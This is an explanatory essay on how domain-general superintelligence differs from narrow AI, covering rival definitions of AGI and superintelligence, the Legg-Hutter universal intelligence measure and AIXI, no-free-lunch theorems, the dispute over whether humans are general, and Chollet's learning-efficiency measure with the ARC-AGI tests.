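# Domain-general superintelligence and how it differs from specialised AI systems

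## Narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence: the basic terms

Artificial superintelligence usually means an AI system that far exceeds people in virtually every field of mental work, from mathematics and medicine to persuasion. Researchers define it by contrast with narrow AI, which is software that works in only one domain or a few, however well it performs there. A domain is a field of tasks that call on related knowledge and skills, such as chess or tax law. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, falls between narrow AI and superintelligence and roughly matches a human being across most cognitive tasks.

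The terms are easy to confuse because narrow AI is often superhuman. A pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than any living person, but it lacks domain generality, the capacity to succeed across many different domains and to combine material from them. Generality is a matter of degree, which causes most of the difficulty in the subject.

### Narrow AI

A chess engine is the standard example of narrow AI. It searches a very large number of possible continuations from the current position, scores the positions it reaches and plays the move that leads to the best score it can force. IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and engines have since grown stronger and can now beat any human player. But a chess engine can't do anything else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) wrote in *Superintelligence*, "It plays chess; it can do no other." The philosophers Chilson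 and Schwitzgebel (2026) write in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that the cleverest chess program could not find its way to city hall, and that a self-driving car's software could not submit a valid chess move even with a chessboard in plain view of its camera.

Even within chess, an engine can have blind spots. The forum post *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes a position in which White has extra pieces that can't accomplish anything, and Black can keep moving his king indefinitely. A human player sees at once that this is a draw, but Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, rated the position as clearly winning for White until someone played the moves out.

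Recommendation systems are a common kind of narrow AI. An online shop's software suggests books or albums based on a customer's earlier purchases and ratings, typically by finding customers with similar histories and offering what they liked. Such a program can rank ten thousand novels for one reader without any information about their plots, so it cannot summarise a book it recommends or answer a question about the ending.

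AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, is the most impressive of the three. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Laboratories used to spend months or years working out the shape of a single protein. AlphaFold cannot decide which protein is worth studying, plan an experiment to check its prediction, or discuss the result with a doctor. In *From AGI to ASI*, Google DeepMind's own researchers (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) do not count AlphaFold or AlphaGo, the company's program for the board game Go, as a superintelligence, because each is superhuman in only one domain.

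An AI system is narrow if it handles only a limited range of tasks, however well it performs them. Writers sometimes speak of a "chess superintelligence" or an "engineering superintelligence", where the qualifier limits the term to that domain. Without a qualifier, "superintelligence" means a general system.

### General-purpose models and AGI

A general-purpose model is a single trained model that people can use for many different tasks. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are the main example, even though their basic training task, predicting the next word in a passage of text, is as specific as chess. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser reports an explanation from Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google. Predicting the next word well takes not only grammar but also a great deal of knowledge about the world. A model that correctly continues sentences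 about thousands of chemical reactions has picked up some chemistry. It can therefore do things for which nobody directly trained it, and there is no fixed list of tasks people can give it. Present-day models can also use other software for tasks they do poorly.

"General-purpose" describes the range of a model's uses. "AGI", as most people now use it, also implies a level of performance, but definitions of that level differ. Genewein and colleagues use it for a system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. An earlier Google DeepMind statement, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, describes AGI as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, without specifying which humans. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who promoted AGI when the field was unfashionable, does not define it by any human characteristic and calls the human level "an arbitrary point".

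Because the definitions are so loose, informed people can look at the same models and disagree about whether AGI exists. As Musser recounts, OpenAI suggested on 3 September 2026 that AGI had arrived or was imminent with the release of its model Astra. Agüera y Arcas thinks it arrived years earlier, with the first large language models, and made that case in a 2023 essay with the computer scientist Peter Norvig. Joscha Bach, another early advocate of AGI, thinks it has not arrived, because a truly intelligent system would not need to consume the whole internet to learn. Goertzel has used Astra and finds that it does only what he could do himself, but faster. More testing would not settle the disagreement, because Agüera y Arcas counts the tasks a model can attempt, Bach considers how efficiently it learns, and Goertzel looks for creativity.

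Musser recommends separating generality (the range of tasks a system can do) from level (how well it does them), which clears up some of the confusion. Calculators perform at a superhuman level but have almost no generality. The first large language models were general but barely articulate. A superintelligence needs both a high level of performance and a great deal of generality.

### Superintelligence

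The idea of superintelligence is older than the word. In 1965, I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* reprints the passage. Because "all" intellectual activities include designing machines, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones again. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion". The abstract of Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good also guessed there that the first one would contain vast artificial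 neural circuitry, which looks like a good guess now that artificial neural networks underlie the leading models.

Bostrom has given two definitions of superintelligence, with important differences. The earlier one, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998), describes an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", from creative work in science to wisdom and dealing with other people. The intellect could run on a digital computer, a set of networked computers, cultured brain tissue or something else, and it might or might not be conscious. Bostrom excludes companies and the scientific community. They accomplish things that no individual can, but in his view they are not intellects, and in many fields they do much worse than one human brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

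Most writers now cite the 2014 version, from Bostrom's book. It defines a superintelligence as an intellect whose mental performance is far above that of humans in "virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Chilson and Schwitzgebel). It replaces the earlier version's phrase "the best human brains" with "humans", and "practically every field" with "virtually all domains of interest".

Good's definition is the strictest of the three. A machine would fail it if one gifted person could match the machine in a single intellectual activity. Both of Bostrom's versions allow a few exceptions, but neither specifies how many. The 2014 version is also unclear about whether the machine has to beat an average person or the best one. Genewein and colleagues go further than either and compare the machine with large groups of experts. A system could therefore be a superintelligence under one of these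 definitions and fall well short under another, even if everyone agrees about what it can do.

### The ladder from narrow to general

Discussions of AI progress usually treat narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence as successive stages of increasing capability, with AGI at about human level. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, whom Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, expected engineers to combine more and more methods until narrow AI gradually became less narrow. Bostrom compared AI progress to a train that might not even slow down at "Humanville Station", because he saw no reason for progress to stop naturally at the human level.

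If systems and people are ranked by how many kinds of task they can handle, Deep Blue is at the bottom, below every human being, including those it could beat at chess. A person who plays chess badly can also cook, argue, comfort a friend and learn to drive. Deep Blue could only play chess, and playing it better would not have raised its rank.

In the late 1950s, several experts believed that building a successful chess machine would mean reaching the core of human intellect. Strong play seemed to require abstract concepts, flexible planning and perhaps a model of the opponent's thinking. According to Bostrom, a special-purpose algorithm on a fast processor turned out to be enough. A computer's victory over Kasparov therefore provided little evidence about machine abilities beyond chess.

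Superhuman performance at one task suggests general ability only if a narrow system could not achieve it. Bostrom reported in 2014 that many researchers thought fully human-level understanding of language was such a task. They called it "AI-complete", meaning that whoever solved it would have solved, or nearly solved, the rest of AI. Agüera y Arcas similarly calls language "AGI-complete". Critics including Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that abilities can be ranked on a single scale, but the progression from narrow AI to general AI to superintelligence still shapes the vocabulary.

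### How the contrast has aged

Bostrom surveyed the AI in use in 2014 and concluded that it was widespread but essentially all narrow, which was an accurate description of the 2010s. Hearing aids used it to filter out background noise, and route-finders used it to give directions. Other programs filtered spam, approved card payments or priced airline seats. High-frequency trading algorithms accounted for more than half of the shares traded on American stock markets.

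Software of this sort still runs all over the internet in December 2026, now alongside general-purpose models. The leading ones this month are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. Mills (2026) reported on 30 September, in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, that Google had first shown its model to a small group of cybersecurity partners. A version named Carbon became generally available on 10 November, according to Franzen (2026) in *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available*.

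The makers no longer sell such models for a single job. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* advertises one model for coding, finance and the sciences. Tests now cover more fields too. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports how all three companies' models performed on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, biology, law and quantitative trading. It ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but calls it bad at software engineering. In 2014, no program could have attempted more than a small part of such a test.

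Genewein and colleagues list recent achievements of AI systems that used large amounts of computing power. One system constructed a proof that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. Another translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. In biomedicine, groups of AI agents have compared hypotheses in tournaments to look for new uses for existing drugs.

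The distinction between narrow and general AI still holds, but it now settles only the easy cases. A recommendation system, for example, is clearly not a superintelligence. General-purpose models are harder to classify. Genewein and colleagues describe current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough even for AGI, whereas OpenAI has suggested that AGI may be here. A network in which general-purpose models pass work to one another and to specialist programs is even harder to classify.

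To judge whether such a system, or such a network, is a domain-general superintelligence, one has to answer five questions:

1. Which domains count? "Virtually all domains of interest" does not specify whose interest, or whether skills such as grasping an object or reading a face belong on the list.
2. Must the skills be present already, or is it enough that the system could learn them? A model might know nothing of a new board game in the morning and beat everyone at it by the evening.
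3. How should one measure breadth? Language models score above the human average on IQ tests, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that this establishes general intelligence of a human level.
4. How should one treat gaps? A system might prove theorems that defeat every mathematician and still fail at something a child can do.
5. What counts as one system? Bostrom's 1998 definition admits a set of networked computers and excludes the scientific community, and a large network of AI agents has something in common with both.

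## Choosing which domains count and whom to compare with

Deciding whether a system far exceeds humans in "virtually all domains of interest" requires a list of domains and a group of humans to compare it with. The longest possible list contains every task that a computer program could describe. This list is far too long to use as a checklist, but researchers have worked out its mathematics in detail, and the problems they found also apply to shorter lists.

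### The Legg-Hutter measure

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and express this as a formula. They define an environment as anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and a reward, a number that is higher when the agent does better. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins if the guess is correct. The goal is part of the environment, which determines what earns a reward. Chess, tax returns and chemistry experiments all fit this description.

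The formula adds up an agent's results over all such environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent, meaning any rule that picks the next action on the basis of everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment. The sum (Σ) runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, between 0 and 1.
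- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Mathematicians call this its Kolmogorov complexity. A string of a trillion zeros has a very short program, whereas the record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has none much shorter than the record itself.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of program length halves it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.

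The formula needs weights because infinitely many environments cannot have equal shares of a finite total. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They illustrate it with a typical IQ test question, which asks for the next number in the series 2, 4, 6, 8. Almost everyone answers 10. A fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next, but nobody regards 58 as the intelligent answer.

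Suppose only three environments exist, with shortest programs of 3, 5 and 10 bits. Their weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A specialist that scores a perfect 1 in the 10-bit environment and 0 in the other two gets a total of about 0.001. A generalist that scores 0.5 in all three gets half the sum of the weights, or about 0.079. The generalist's total is about 80 times the specialist's, although it scores only half as much in the 10-bit environment.

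Legg and Hutter reason in the same way about Deep Blue, comparing it with a crude learner that keeps a table of past actions and rewards. Nine times out of ten the learner repeats the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. It scores higher than Deep Blue because it can exploit simple regularities in many environments. Legg and Hutter also point out that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it.

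The measure therefore distinguishes narrow from general systems, but it does not track what people care about. A task as complicated as running a hospital takes a very long program to describe, so it gets a tiny weight, and simple puzzles dominate the total. Legg and Hutter are unsure whether a human would score especially well, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses. They suggest that some machine-learning algorithms might not be far behind. In principle, a system could outscore every human on this measure without being superhuman at anything people want done.

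Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) try to estimate the score and acknowledge that the measure is hard to turn into a practical test.

### AIXI and the reference machine

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI is a mathematical ideal that no computer can run, because its definition relies on K. At each step it considers every computable environment consistent with events so far, weights each by its simplicity, calculates the expected reward of every possible course of action, and takes the first action of the best one. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, treat AIXI as the end point of a continuum of intelligence, which real systems can only approach. They note that a more specialised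 algorithm may beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks, but AIXI eventually overtakes it as the set broadens, provided both have had the same training data.

The weights have a serious problem, however. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so the measure assumes a fixed "reference machine", an idealised computer that can run any program. Another machine may give different lengths. For example, the 10-bit environment of the three above could be chess, with its length measured on the original reference machine, A. A second machine, B, could have chess as a built-in command that takes only 2 bits, and could run any program written for A with 3 extra bits added at the start.

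| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Length and weight of the first environment | 3 bits, 1/8 | 6 bits, 1/64 |
| Length and weight of the second environment | 5 bits, 1/32 | 8 bits, 1/256 |
| Length and weight of chess | 10 bits, 1/1,024 | 2 bits, 1/4 |
| Specialist's score (1 at chess, 0 elsewhere) | 0.001 | 0.250 |
| Generalist's score (0.5 everywhere) | 0.079 | 0.135 |

The specialist now wins, although neither agent has changed. It wins on any machine that gives chess more weight than the other two environments combined.

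The values of K that two machines give for the same environment differ by at most the length of the program that lets one machine simulate the other, however complicated the environment is. A difference of a few bits hardly matters when measuring the complexity of a long text, but in the Legg-Hutter formula, 3 extra bits divide an environment's weight by eight.

Legg and Hutter knew that changing the machine could reorder agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how large the effect can be without that restriction. They constructed a machine that gives a very high weight to one peculiar environment, which behaves normally while the agent follows a certain fixed policy but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. An AIXI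 built on that machine strongly expects this punishment from the start. It therefore keeps to the policy unless the policy's expected reward is almost zero, and never discovers that leaving it would not be punished. If the policy is a poor one, this version of AIXI scores close to the minimum on an ordinary machine. Conversely, any policy that a computer can carry out, even "do nothing", scores close to the maximum on some machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

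Leike and Hutter call these machines unnatural, and nobody would pick one by accident, but researchers have not agreed on what makes a machine natural. One could require that it be easy to simulate on some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still lists the problem as a known defect of AIXI. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for weighting them. Including every domain therefore still requires choosing weights, and the choice can determine which of two agents counts as more intelligent.

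### The no-free-lunch theorem

In the 1990s, David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved versions of what is now called the no-free-lunch theorem. It states that all learning algorithms have the same average error on unseen cases if every possible problem is included and weighted equally. This seems to rule out general learners.

In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) illustrate the theorems with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. A learner has tasted six kinds, none of them tasty, and has to predict the other two. Each of those two could be tasty or not, so there are four possibilities. The table counts the mistakes made by a learner that predicts the pattern will continue and by one that predicts the first unseen kind will be tasty.

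| Truth about the two unseen kinds | Mistakes if the guess is "not tasty, not tasty" | Mistakes if the guess is "tasty, not tasty" |
|---|---|---|
| Not tasty, not tasty | 0 | 1 |
| Not tasty, tasty | 1 | 2 |
| Tasty, not tasty | 1 | 0 |
| Tasty, tasty | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

Both learners get half their predictions wrong on average, and so would any other learner. The six bowls already tasted make no difference, because all four possibilities are consistent with them.

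People often take the theorem to show that every problem needs its own specialised algorithm, as Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) do in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They say that any definition of general intelligence that covers everything computable is infeasible. They also argue that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each.

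The theorem's weak point is that it gives every problem equal weight. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, point out that if every sequence of sky colours is equally likely, a thousand years of blue skies provide no evidence that tomorrow's sky will be blue rather than green. The theorem in effect assumes that nobody can learn from experience, so all learners do equally badly. Lattimore and Hutter prove that if simple problems have more weight, some algorithm does better than chance. They admit that the result is extremely weak, since the advantage may be tiny.

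Wolpert replied to this criticism that anyone who claims the real world favours a particular algorithm has to justify that claim, and cannot do so by pure reasoning. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert needs a justification too, because a uniform distribution over problems is itself a strong assumption. They defend a weaker version of the theorem that does not need this assumption. For any algorithm that learns from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. So no such algorithm is best at everything, and each one depends on built-in assumptions about which patterns to expect.

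Neither version of the theorem rules out a superintelligence. By definition, a superintelligence has to beat people, and it can do that without beating every possible program on every conceivable problem. If the theorem limits machines, it equally limits any person who learns by a fixed rule. Wolpert said he was not claiming that all algorithms are equivalent in practice.

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) offer experimental evidence that the problems people care about have enough in common for one learner to handle many of them. They first used trained neural networks to compress the labels in real datasets. If a network predicts the labels well, one can store them in fewer bits, although one must also store the network. For most of the datasets, the compressed labels and the network together still took up much less space than the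 plain list of labels, which would almost never happen with random labels.

Goldblum and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on tables of data, such as records of online advertising clicks and airline delays, with each entry presented as a pixel. The networks learned from these tables even though the data had no spatial structure, and a mathematical bound guaranteed that much of their accuracy would carry over to new data. Language models also assigned higher probability to simple number sequences, even before any training.

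Somebody collected each of these datasets expecting to find a pattern, but human interests select domains in much the same way, so this is only a weak objection here. The experiments also weaken Goldfeder and colleagues' argument about finite energy, which works only if each task needs a separate effort. If tasks share structure, what a system learns from one helps with others. How far a specialist can still outperform a generalist with a given amount of resources is a separate question.

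Even a good general learner needs suitable examples. Lattimore and Hutter describe sixteen items, numbered in binary from 0000 to 1111, where each item's correct label is its first digit. A learner that always picks the simplest rule consistent with its data, and is trained on only the first eight items, will label every item 0 and get the other eight wrong. With a random selection of items, it would probably find the right rule. A system may therefore be narrow because of its training data, in which case a broader selection would fix it.

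### Are humans general?

Discussions of AGI usually treat humans as the model of general intelligence. In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that the concept of general intelligence was "complete BS". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). Elon Musk agreed, writing "Demis is right" (Benzinga, *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun*).

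Goldfeder, LeCun and two co-authors set out the case at length in February 2026. They separate two reasons for calling humans general. One is that an ordinary educated person can do a wide range of things, such as planning, walking and abstract thinking. The other is that people can specialise in anything, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. They consider both reasons circular, because humans will always meet a standard of generality based on the range of human abilities.

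Goldfeder and colleagues argue that evolution fitted people for survival in the physical world. Walking feels easy to people and chess feels hard, but chess is much easier for computers, a contrast known as Moravec's paradox. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the best chess player in history. Writing a program that plays far better than Carlsen is not particularly difficult, so they conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards and that humans as a species are bad at it. They add that some animals navigate by echolocation, which humans cannot do at a high level.

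Hassabis objects that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, an objection also attributed to Musk. No finite being does well at every computable task. But a human brain, like the idealised computer known as a Turing machine, could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. In that sense, Hassabis wrote, brains are "extremely general".

Goldfeder and colleagues reply that humans have neither kind of intelligence. They doubt that the brain is equivalent to a Turing machine. Even if it is, people's limited time, memory and attention let them handle only "a tiny sliver" of all possible problems. On this view, people feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

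The two sides disagree less about what people can do than about which limits to ignore. Hassabis ignores limits of time and memory, while Goldfeder and colleagues insist on counting them. Counting them is more useful for judging AI systems. With unlimited memory, any laptop could compute anything computable, even one that runs only a chess engine, so what a system could compute in principle does not separate general systems from narrow ones.

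However, the Carlsen example is weaker than it looks because it concerns how well people play chess, whereas generality concerns how many different things they can do. Humans did not evolve to play chess, yet they invented it and millions have learned it, which suggests considerable breadth. Echolocation is a better example of a gap in human abilities. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that humans cannot detect electrical fields in water, and that nearly all human plans would fail in the deep sea or interstellar space.

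If humans cover only a small part of the space of possible tasks, a system could far exceed them in everything they do and still be a long way from universal intelligence. Superintelligence is still a meaningful idea, but it is relative to human abilities and interests. Goldfeder and colleagues would rather give up generality as a goal and aim for adaptability, the speed and range with which a system learns new tasks.

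Their survey of definitions also gives four answers to which domains count: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, and anything important that humans can do. The Legg-Hutter measure uses the first. The phrase "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter is close to the last. Bostrom's "domains of interest" fits best with "anything important", which would include tasks that people badly want done but cannot do themselves.

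### How much the weights matter

Genewein and colleagues suggest that the Legg-Hutter measure could better reflect human concerns if it excluded tasks of no current or future human interest, or gave them less weight. Strict exclusion would invalidate many of the theorems about AIXI, but it would keep trivial puzzles from dominating the score.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that any list of domains can be more than an arbitrary choice. To give a system a single score for general intelligence, someone has to divide mental work into types of task, decide how much each type matters, measure the system's performance on each and combine the results. One way of doing this might give a score of 3.56, while another, about equally plausible, would give a very different score. Visual perception, grasping with five fingers and responding to emotional cues all take intelligence, and there is no obvious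 way to weigh any of them against solving verbal puzzles. They think that using typical human strengths as the standard would not help, because it only favours what one species happens to be good at.

The objection is convincing for single scores, but it is less of a problem for the definition of superintelligence, because the choice of weights matters only when a system is better than human experts in some domains and worse in others. If the experts score 60 in each of mathematics, medicine and manual work, a system that scores 90, 80 and 70 is ahead of them whatever the weights are. A system that scores 95, 95 and 20 beats the experts with equal weights, averaging 70. If manual work counts for 60 per cent of the total and the other two domains for 20 per cent each, the same system gets 50 and loses.

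A superintelligence in Bostrom's sense is ahead of humans almost everywhere, so hardly any reasonable weighting of domains would put it behind. But the word "virtually" in his definition allows exceptions, and their share of the total depends on how the domains are divided. A system that is superhuman in every domain on a list of twenty except manual work succeeds in 95 per cent of them. If manual work is divided into ten trades, from surgery to carpentry, the same system succeeds in 19 domains out of 29, or about 66 per cent. If mathematics is divided into ten branches instead, the figure rises to about 97 per cent.

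The size of the domains also matters. If each chess position were its own domain, Stockfish's blind spots would keep it from being superhuman in all of chess. If domains were divided finely enough, even an extremely capable system would probably fall short in some of them, so the definition makes sense only for domains of a reasonable size.

The phrase "of interest" also leaves open whether physical skills count. Hassabis's definition of AGI covers only cognitive tasks, and Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine refers to intellectual activities, so a system without a body could qualify under either. A list based on paid work would include nursing and plumbing, and the same system would fail much of it unless it could control capable robots. Which list is appropriate depends on the question. A list of cognitive tasks suits the question of whether AI could outdo every scientist,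 but finding out whether AI could replace all human labour requires the list based on paid work.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that general intelligence is always relative to a range of goals and environments of interest. The sensible response to their objection is therefore to state which domains are on the list and to try several other lists. The choice of list hardly matters if a system comes out ahead on every plausible one, but if the verdict changes from list to list, the system's abilities are too uneven for a simple yes or no.

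### Whom to compare with

Whether an AI counts as superintelligent can depend as much on which people it is compared with as on which domains are chosen. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, use two standards. In *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), on their book's website, they call an AI "superhuman" if it is clearly better overall than the smartest individual humans at solving problems and finding out what is true, even if top humans still do better at a few tasks. They reserve "superintelligence" for an AI that no individual or real-world group can compete with in any practically important domain.

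| Yardstick | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Median human | AGI, for Genewein and colleagues |
| Well-educated adult | AGI, in a 2025 definition by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues |
| Best individual humans | "Superhuman AI", for Yudkowsky and Soares |
| Real-world groups of humans | "Superintelligence", for Yudkowsky and Soares |
| Large, well-coordinated groups of experts | Superintelligence, for Genewein and colleagues |
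| All of humanity combined | "Strong superintelligence", for Bostrom |

The median human is an uneven standard. Most adults see, walk and hold conversations very well, so the standard is high for everyday abilities. But the median adult cannot read a brain scan or draft a patent, so a system with modest knowledge of radiology or patent law would exceed the standard in that field. Using a well-educated adult instead raises the standard for reading, writing and reasoning, but changes little in the professions, because an educated person has usually trained for only one.

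Comparing a system with the best human in each field removes this weakness, but it measures the system against an imaginary person. No one is at once the world's best surgeon, novelist and number theorist, so a system that beat all three would have a combination of abilities that no human has ever had.

A large group is harder to beat than an individual, but only at some kinds of work. Ten thousand engineers can design an airliner, which no individual could do, but ten thousand poets would probably not write a better sonnet than the best of them could alone. Genewein and colleagues allow for both cases by setting the standard at the best that a large group drawn from all of humanity could hypothetically achieve, whether through its best member or a team of the ideal size.

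They also require a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, using the technology and knowledge available in 2010. Such a group is roughly the size of a whole specialised research field or a large corporation. The system should also be at least about ten times faster. With 20,000 experts, the humans would put in 200,000 person-years of work, and the machine would have to produce a better result within about a year. It would have to do this in virtually all domains of human activity.

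The human experts are limited to the technology of 2010 because people become more capable as their tools improve, so a standard based on the latest technology would keep changing. In the extreme case, humans could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and giving it the task. Genewein and colleagues judge that their group of experts, with the technology of 2010, could not do this in ten years.

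They consider an alternative definition, which they call "human obsolescence". Under it, a system is a superintelligence if it performs virtually the same alone as it does with a large group of humans. They regard this as a higher standard, possibly much higher, because people working with powerful AI may keep contributing something for a long time. They prefer the first definition.

Yudkowsky and Soares's definition is easier to meet than DeepMind's in one respect, because it compares the system with real groups, with their delays and quarrels, rather than perfectly coordinated ones. It is harder to meet in another, because the system must win in every practically important domain, while Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind require "virtually all". A machine that could outdo any research field but could not run a competent police investigation might meet DeepMind's definition but not Yudkowsky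 and Soares's.

DeepMind's standard is hard to apply directly because nobody can recruit 20,000 experts for a ten-year contest in each domain, or recreate the conditions of 2010 for them. Judges would have to estimate what such a group could have achieved, perhaps from the record of large scientific and engineering projects. That is feasible for drug discovery or chip design, where such projects have existed, but much harder for persuasion or political strategy, where nobody has a good record of what thousands of coordinated experts can do.

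Consider a system that works at the level of a human expert in a very broad set of fields, but never above it. It would surpass the median human in most professions and have expertise in more fields than any living person, but the best specialist in each field would still outperform it. Genewein and colleagues say that such a system would arguably be a form of superintelligence, and they place it between their definitions of AGI and superintelligence.

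## Choosing between skills already present and the ability to learn

Even after the domains and human comparison group are chosen, the claim that a system "far exceeds humans in medicine" can mean either that it practises medicine better than doctors do today or that it could learn to, given textbooks, patient records and some time. Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI partly by whether they refer to AI that can do tasks "out of the box" or AI that can learn to do them.

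Suppose that one system, the library, has 5,000 skills at expert level and can't learn any more. Another, the apprentice, starts with 50 skills but can reach expert level at a new one by studying its manual for a day. A single apprentice would need 4,950 days, more than thirteen years, to catch up, but a hundred copies that share what they learn would need about seven weeks. If a government then rewrites its tax code, the apprentice can learn the new rules in a day, while the library's knowledge of tax stays permanently out of date.

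Real systems combine existing skills with the ability to learn. A large language model, for example, has a huge number of skills from its training and can also learn new things from the text it is given, so nobody can tell from a good exam score alone how much the model worked out and how much it already knew.

### Chollet's definition

*On the Measure of Intelligence*, a 2019 paper by the AI researcher François Chollet, proposed the best-known definition based on learning. It equates a system's intelligence with its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over some range of tasks. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs Chollet's tests, accordingly defines AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans. On this view, skill alone is a poor guide to intelligence, because developers can make a system good at almost any one task with enough built-in rules or training data. The same system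 may still fail at a task they did not foresee.

Chollet corrects for bought skill with three quantities:

- **Priors** are what the system already has when it meets the task, such as rules that its programmers wrote in.
- **Experience** is the information about the task that the system gets from examples or practice.
- **Generalisation difficulty** is how far the test goes beyond the practice. It is zero if the simplest solution to the practice cases also solves the test.

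Like Legg and Hutter, Chollet measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces something. The full formula averages over many tasks and possible courses of training, and weights the tasks. For a single task, its core is a fraction:

generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Suppose a new card game has a generalisation difficulty of 0.8. A program that starts with priors of 0.1 and needs experience of 0.3 scores 0.8 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3) = 2. A second program, whose programmers built in a lot of card strategy, has priors of 0.6 and needs experience of only 0.2, so it scores 0.8 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2) = 1. The second program learned the game with less practice, but it is rated half as intelligent because its programmers had already given it much of the strategy.

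Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, for the same reason nobody can calculate the Legg-Hutter score. People also disagree about whether efficient learning is the whole of intelligence. In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of it.

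A more practical drawback of using the formula to judge superintelligence is that it penalises a system for what it already knows. A model that has absorbed the whole medical literature, and can therefore master a new specialty in an hour, could score lower than one that starts with no knowledge and takes a year. Anyone competing with these systems would worry more about the first.

### The ARC-AGI tests

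Chollet's ARC-AGI tests are meant to keep priors and experience roughly equal for everyone instead of calculating them. The puzzles rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as recognising objects, counting and simple geometry, so solvers need no language or facts about the world. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. In one puzzle, each row of a three-by-three grid contains a single grey cell, whose position determines the colour of the whole row.

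ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, consists of games. The agent receives a 64-by-64 grid in sixteen colours and a set of legal actions, but is not told the rules or the goal (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). It has to work out what the objects are, what each action does and what counts as winning by taking actions. The score depends on how many actions the agent takes on each level, compared with the median for people who completed that level the first time they played the game. An agent gets 100 per cent only if it finishes every level in no more actions than that median. The number of actions is thus a proxy for Chollet's "experience".

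*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that humans can solve every game, but this doesn't mean each person solves all of them. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) uses logs of human play to put the average tester at 48 per cent on the public games.

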